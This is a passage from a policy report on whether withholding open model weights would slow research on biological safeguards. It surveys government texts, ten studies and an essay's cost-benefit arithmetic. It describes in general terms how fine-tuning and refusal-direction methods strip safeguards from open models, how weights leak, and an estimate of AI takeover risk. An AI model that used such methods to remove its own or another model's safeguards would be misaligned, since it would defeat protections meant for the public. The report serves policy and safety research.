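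An appendix shows how the process might work for a person trying to make a weapon with a model's help. Experts would rate how much training the person would need, from none to a specialised doctorate, and how hard the materials are to get, from a local shop to a heavily regulated supplier. The two scales make a grid of 16 cells, each with suggested responses. Restricting access to certain models is an option in 11 cells, and in two of those it is the only one. No cell takes account of the research that the restriction would stop. NTIA offered the grid only as an illustration, but an agency that copied it could restrict a model without considering that loss.

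NTIA also wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most commenters who estimated the overall gap put it between six and 18 months. Epoch AI's more recent average is four months. The runway indicates how quickly a government must act, but not the downsides of acting.

### Later official and expert texts

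President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. That July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which calls open models essential for academic research because rigorous experiments often need weights and training data. The plan leaves developers to decide whether to release a model and proposes more computing power for academics. It does not measure the research benefit, and its biosecurity provisions focus on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

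Britain had no framework aimed specifically at advanced open-weight models in mid-2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a Brussels think tank report (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Britain's AI Security Institute has contributed mainly through research, including *Deep Ignorance* and the experiment on filtered protein models. Its advice on filtered biological models also deals mostly with risk, since it concerns whether a filter is strong enough to support a release.

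The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts research among the main benefits of open weights because more people can study a model and find its flaws, though the report adds that this is not guaranteed. Its chapter on open-weight models does not mention defensive biological research, although a later chapter notes that AI can support biosecurity in general. The open-weight chapter identifies one "key" gap in evidence, which is how well safeguards against misuse work in the real world. The size of the research benefit is just as uncertain, but the chapter doesn't list it as a gap.

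The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets research priorities, not policy. Its summary credits open-weight models with "unique benefits for research and customization". For biological security, it calls for better data filters, unlearning that survives tampering, and tests of whether someone can train the removed knowledge back in. Those tests require access to a model's weights, but the summary does not discuss which models researchers would need or who should supply them.

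| Text | Is research a benefit? | Is defensive biology named as a benefit of open weights? | Evidence for the research benefit | Researcher access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | Yes, at length | No, only biomedical work in general | Papers and public comments | To some closed models, mainly to foresee risks |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Yes | No | None cited | More computing and models for academics, alongside open weights |
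| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | No | Published research | For auditors before release, or release in stages |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Yes, briefly | No, but it is a research priority | Expert agreement | Secure access for outside evaluators |

None of the four presents controlled access as a full replacement for open weights in research.

The same imbalance appears in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out rules for releasing the most capable open-weight models. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. The framework lists research benefits such as interpretability and independent replication, then describes six stages of risk management. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable harm and "yellow lines" for early warnings, but no equivalent lines for benefits. The listed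 benefits again include cyber defence but not biological defence. The framework also cites a Chinese standards body, TC260, which wants developers and open-source communities to agree on clearer rules for disclosing risks and prohibiting uses.

### Is the imbalance justified?

Officials can reasonably argue that the benefits of safeguard research are hard to measure. These benefits are spread across many developers, including closed ones that never took part in the research, and may take years to appear. The best result is an attack that doesn't happen, which nobody can observe. Özcan and colleagues found little direct evidence on what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they had to use figures from other fields. One study valued open science at €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and another estimated that open-source software would add about 2.2% to national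 economies in the long run. Neither figure covers AI weights, and national income would be a poor measure of a safeguard's value.

Release also cannot be undone, whereas a developer that withholds weights now can publish them next year. It therefore makes sense to examine the risk more strictly than the benefit.

These points justify less than they seem to. NTIA's grid does not quantify weapons risk either. Experts use it to place a case in one of a few ordered categories, and they could do the same for research benefits. Irreversibility is a good reason to wait when the danger is unclear, but how long to wait depends partly on what would be lost by waiting, which reviewers can't judge without looking at the research.

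Governments have not consistently favoured restriction when the research benefit was unmeasured. In 2024 NTIA recommended against restrictions without knowing how large the benefit was, and its fact sheet presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models' key components widely available. If a future review had a detailed score for biological risk and only a paragraph about research, officials could easily recommend restrictions while knowing no more than NTIA did about the benefit they were giving up.

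Vague claims about benefits are also easy to apply too broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite this passage in a framework for frontier models but leave out the condition. They take the risks of frontier models seriously, but the sentence they cite does not support releasing them.

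### What a review could measure

A review could grade research much as NTIA graded weapons risk, by rating each study on two scales. The first would record the minimum access the study needs: prompts, a fine-tuning service, activations or full weights. The second would record which model it needs: any competent older one, a recent large one, or the particular model under review. A study would count strongly in favour of releasing a model only if it scored high on both. These scales follow NTIA's comparisons with closed models and with weights that are already public.

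The grades would differ considerably among the experiments on biological safeguards. Studies of the refusal direction need deep access but can use older models, and matched filtering runs hardly need a finished model's weights. Measuring how much fine-tuning undoes a very large model's safeguards requires that particular model, although its developer could allow the test without publishing the weights.

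Officials could check that last possibility by asking a research team to run the same tampering test on an open-weight model and through a company's controlled service, and to record the delays, the costs and whatever the company did not permit. A few such trials would remove much of the guesswork about whether access programmes are good enough.

A review could also count how often earlier findings from open-weight models changed a safeguard or a release decision. Anthropic, for example, cited outsiders' tests of unlearning when it chose to study data filtering instead. For biological defence, reviewers could ask groups working on vaccines and outbreaks which open models they rely on, and what they would lose by moving to a closed service.

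Such measures would miss unplanned discoveries. Researchers also have an incentive to report that they need weights, so officials should not rely on a survey alone. The CSET team avoided that problem by judging the papers itself.

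## Would withholding weights slow defensive research?

How much research a restriction would cost depends on which weights it covers and for how long. Four possible policies differ a great deal in this respect:

- Under a full ban, nobody may publish the weights of any new model, whatever its size or subject.
- Under a threshold, developers may publish weights unless the model, with its safeguards removed, could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon.
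- Under a filtering rule, developers may publish weights only after removing dangerous biology from the training data.
- Under a delay, developers first offer a model through their own service and publish the weights some months later, after testing.

Few people in the industry openly support a full ban. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier models. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied in the company's *Our position on open-weights models* that it had never advocated one. He called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

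Mandatory tests imply a threshold, because a government has to decide what happens to a model that fails. Tse and colleagues' framework combines a threshold with a delay. A developer suspends release if a model crosses a red line, and uses staged or restricted access for models in a middle zone.

### Ten studies under each policy

The table applies the four policies to ten earlier studies. The verdicts are this report's, not the researchers'. Each verdict assumes the policy was already in force when the models in the study came out. A policy adopted today would not stop anyone from repeating these studies, because existing weights would remain available.

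| Study | Models | What it needed | Full ban | Threshold | Filtering rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, up to 70 billion parameters | Weights of a model that refuses | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Later |
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models, 1.8–72 billion | Activations | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Later |
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, Mixtral-8x7B | Weights holding the knowledge to remove | Blocked | Allowed | Harder | Later |
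| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B after unlearning | The defended model's weights | Blocked | Allowed | Harder | Later |
| *The Safety Gap Toolkit* | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, 0.5–405 billion | Weights in many sizes | Blocked | Probably allowed | Harder | Later |
| Black and colleagues | Evo 2, 7 billion | Weights of a filtered model | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Later |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Its own models, 6.9 billion | Open data and code, computing power | Allowed, but no released models | Allowed | Allowed, but no released unfiltered twin | Allowed |
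| Maiwald and colleagues | Their own protein models, up to 3 billion | Public sequences, computing power | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI's own weights before release | Allowed, but with little purpose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude | Private weights, paid testers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

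A full ban would have blocked six of the ten studies. The *Deep Ignorance* team could still have done its experiment, using older or closed models to build the filter, but could not have shared the trained models. Li and colleagues could not have posted their treated copy of Zephyr either, so outsiders would have had to rebuild the defence before attacking it. An exemption for models below 10 billion parameters would have allowed the studies of Zephyr and Evo 2, along with the work on smaller models in the others.

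The harm from a full ban would also grow over time. After a year without releases, the best open-weight models would be about 16 months behind the best closed ones instead of four, and findings about how open-weight models refuse requests might no longer apply to new systems. Biologists could lose more than safeguard researchers would, because academic laboratories that can't afford to host their design tools could no longer share new ones.

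The threshold would have blocked none of the ten studies, but this is weak evidence that it wouldn't slow future research. Nobody had released a model clearly above such a threshold when these researchers chose their models, and a list of finished studies can't include the ones a threshold would prevent. Those would mostly be attempts to show that a safeguard holds in a model that would otherwise give real help with a weapon. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* suggests that small models are a poor substitute for that purpose. When its developers removed the safeguards from models of many sizes, the gap between the safeguarded and stripped versions widened as the models grew.

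A threshold would make some of this research harder for outsiders, but developers could run such experiments on their own models or give outside researchers controlled access. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning. That requires a credible tampering test, so developers would have to run some of these experiments anyway to apply the threshold.

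The filtering rule would make three studies harder because they needed models that already contained some knowledge of hazardous biology. Researchers could use older models or test their methods on a harmless subject instead. *Deep Ignorance* could not publish the unfiltered model that it used as a comparison to show what filtering achieved. A sensible rule would exempt comparison models that are too weak to help anyone cause harm.

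### What a delay buys

A delay would have postponed the same six studies that a full ban would have stopped. Some developers already delay releasing weights. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. In mid-July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released the weights of its Inkling model but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It had released those too by the end of the month. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to a research project that lasts several months.

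Delaying a model's release protects less in biology than in cybersecurity. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* compares staged release to privately warning a software company about a flaw so that it has time to send out a fix. Nobody can send out a fix for human vulnerability to a virus, and Amodei expects defence against a pandemic agent to take years even in the best case. For biological risk, a delay of months is therefore useful mainly for testing the model, and a developer that finds a serious problem must still be willing to cancel the release.

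Researchers could continue some work during the delay. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service that lets users fine-tune a model with their own data and training objective while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company believes this captures most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial interest in that view. Tinker would be enough for many fine-tuning attacks on safeguards, provided the company allowed the necessary text. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using such a service as a step towards release would usually leave the training data unrestricted so that it could observe realistic misuse. Leaving the data unrestricted would be hard to justify for a model suspected of being dangerous in biology.

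Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers and keeps the others on a server. Users could examine the published layers directly, but couldn't run the full model without the developer. This slows the model down, because data must travel between the user and the server for every token. It is also unclear how easily an attacker could reconstruct the withheld layers of a large model.

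### Expected deaths and safety research

The mid-2025 LessWrong essay that estimated 100,000 expected deaths a year from releasing models that significantly help amateurs nevertheless judged the gain for safety research to be larger. The deaths come mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the author takes to have killed about 30 million people. The author thinks such releases would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like this by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean

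30 million × 0.001 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

so a total of 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of a much deadlier pandemic.

One reader thought the 0.1% estimate was too low. Another thought it was too high, observing that terrorists rarely seem to look for the most damaging attack available. The author agreed that the scarcity of potential bioterrorists lowers the risk, but worried that one widely reported attack might inspire others.

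On the benefit side, the author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. With 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To make up for one year of biological deaths, open weights would need to reduce this toll by only

100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion ≈ 1 part in 16,000

The essay does not include this calculation, but it helps explain the author's conclusion and shows how much that conclusion depends on the risk of takeover. For someone who puts the expected toll a thousand times lower, each year of open weights would have to reduce that toll by about 6%. The author does not fully defend the claim that open weights reduce the risk enough.

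None of this benefit comes from biodefence. Without the effect on loss of control, the author would consider such releases harmful on balance, since they would cause an estimated $100 billion to $1 trillion of damage a year. The essay therefore does not support the idea that open weights offset their biological risk by improving biological safeguards. Its author would not campaign for such releases, and wants any company that makes them to filter out virology data first.

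The benefit also shrinks if companies give outside safety researchers better access to closed models, as a few have started to do. The author also expected open weights to become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research. METR has since found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If open-weight models reach the same level within months, the essay's argument for releasing the most capable ones may soon fail by the author's own standard.

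### Do safety researchers use the largest open models?

The reader who objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models also argued for treating small models differently because they will take longer to become dangerous. Developers could also filter virology out of small models without losing much business, the reader argued, since customers who want the best model will choose a large one anyway. If the reader is right, a size threshold would leave most safety research unaffected for some time.

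Several papers from 2026 used only small models. *ThinkSafe* (2026), on safety training for reasoning models, trained seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including three imitations of R1. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examined the inner workings of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For two of them, its researchers trained a separate tool to read the activations of each layer, for a total of 60 tools. Doing the same for a model the size of R1 would take far more computation.

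Other researchers do use large open models, though not always in ways that require the weights. *TukaBench* (2026) tested jailbreaks in African languages on models including DeepSeek 3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, but accessed the open models through a hosting company's interface. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tracked how internal representations changed between pretraining and safety training in 23 open-weight models with up to 235 billion parameters, which required more access than a text interface provides.

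Four papers are too few to show what is typical, but small models also dominate the language-processing papers that Dong and colleagues counted. Use of models above 70 billion parameters was concentrated in fewer institutions than use of small ones. A threshold would therefore mainly affect a small number of well-equipped groups, although their work may be unusually important for judging frontier systems.

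*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* examines 521 safety research papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol judged how much each one's central result depended on frontier capabilities. Of the 477 it could score, only 13 (2.7%) needed a frontier model, open or closed. Another 33% benefited from stronger models but could have established their main result without them. Among the most cited work, 7.3% needed a frontier model.

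These figures suggest that a threshold would block little safety research, but they don't show that a full ban would be harmless. A 2024 experiment on Llama 3 8B counts as non-frontier work, yet a full ban adopted in 2023 would have prevented it. The count also covers AI safety research in general, and research on biological safeguards may need capable models more often, because a weak model has little dangerous knowledge to restrict.

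### Would anyone need tamper resistance without open weights?

Much of the research that a full ban on releasing weights would stop is about tamper resistance, which means keeping safeguards intact after an attacker has downloaded the model. There would be less need for this research if nobody released weights, so it is misleading to count all of its loss against the ban.

Pointing to the models already in circulation doesn't answer this objection. Those models will remain available for misuse, but better safeguards developed later can't protect copies people have already downloaded.

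A better answer is that weights can be stolen or leaked. A thief who copies a closed model can run it without the company's classifiers. The industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), warns that closed models "can be breached", though it gives no examples. Controlled distribution can fail too. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within about a week.

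How much tamper resistance would help after a theft depends on who has the weights. A government that can steal a frontier model also has the resources to fine-tune it. Novices who download a leaked copy might find this harder, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. Current methods would not delay such a team for long. Casper (2025) estimated in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that the best defences added after pretraining withstand a few dozen to perhaps a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

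An American ban on open-weight releases would not bind Chinese developers, so foreign releases make the need for tamper resistance more certain. Foreign models would also remain available for research. Researchers outside China would lose more from a ban than those in China, though they might switch to Chinese models. Dunivin estimates that, after adjusting for other differences, 37.1% of 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models and 15.0% used other open-weight models. Among papers with no visible link to China, the figures were 9.2% and 18.5%.

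Research on tamper resistance reduces the risk from foreign models only if foreign developers use it. At least one of them, Z.ai, knows about this research. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI cites *Deep Ignorance* and describes data filtering as one of the most durable defences available. Amodei thinks safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because doing so is in its interest too.

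Developers can also use tampering to test closed models. It gives a better estimate of the most a model can do than ordinary prompts, which establish only a minimum. If every developer kept its weights private, tampering would still be useful and companies could apply it to their own models, but they would lose the outside researchers who develop new attacks on open models.

The circularity objection therefore holds for part of the research. If all developers stopped releasing weights, refusals that survive fine-tuning would matter mainly if weights were stolen or customers fine-tuned a hosted model. Tests that use fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities would keep most of their value. But if the policy covered only one country, most of the need for both kinds of research would remain.

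### Why releasing weights is not enough

The companies disagree about whether open weights help people build safeguards. The July letter's signatories argue that open weights let a broad community find weaknesses and develop protections, but the letter uses cybersecurity as its example of defence and does not mention biology. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. Thinking Machines argues that we understand how shallow refusals are "only because researchers could study open weights directly".

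That last claim is slightly too strong, because Qi and colleagues exposed part of the weakness through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But the results about refusal directions did depend on open models. Amodei's narrower point still holds, since research on open weights doesn't automatically produce a working safeguard. Researchers have had access to open models for years but have made little progress on making models tamper-resistant after pretraining. The most promising result, from *Deep Ignorance*, depended more on open data and training code than on finished models.

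Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, and argue that solving them requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. They checked what developers had reported about ten of the most downloaded language-model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned curating data for safety, sometimes in only a few sentences. Only the gpt-oss developers reported tampering tests, and none reported tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported, but other researchers can't build on unreported work.

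Reporting has improved slightly since then. Thinking Machines fine-tuned both Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found they remained comparable to existing open-weight models on biological and other dangerous tasks. But its announcement gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the results were.

Casper and colleagues attribute some of these gaps to weak incentives. Private developers have limited reason to invest in robust safeguards for open-weight models. Researchers who work on such safeguards also risk putting in a lot of effort for a modest reward, because any safeguard will eventually fail. Some major developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that discourage good-faith tests of their safeguards. A ban on releases would weaken developers' incentives further, since a company that never publishes weights has less need for safeguards that work when others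 run the model on their own hardware.

Developers could publish much of the missing information without releasing weights, including how much text a filter removed, how often its classifier made mistakes and which attacks they tried. Outsiders would still need models to test the reported methods on, but small ones with open training data would often be enough. Unless it exempted these small models, a full ban on releasing weights would stop researchers from sharing them, even though they add almost nothing to the biological risk.
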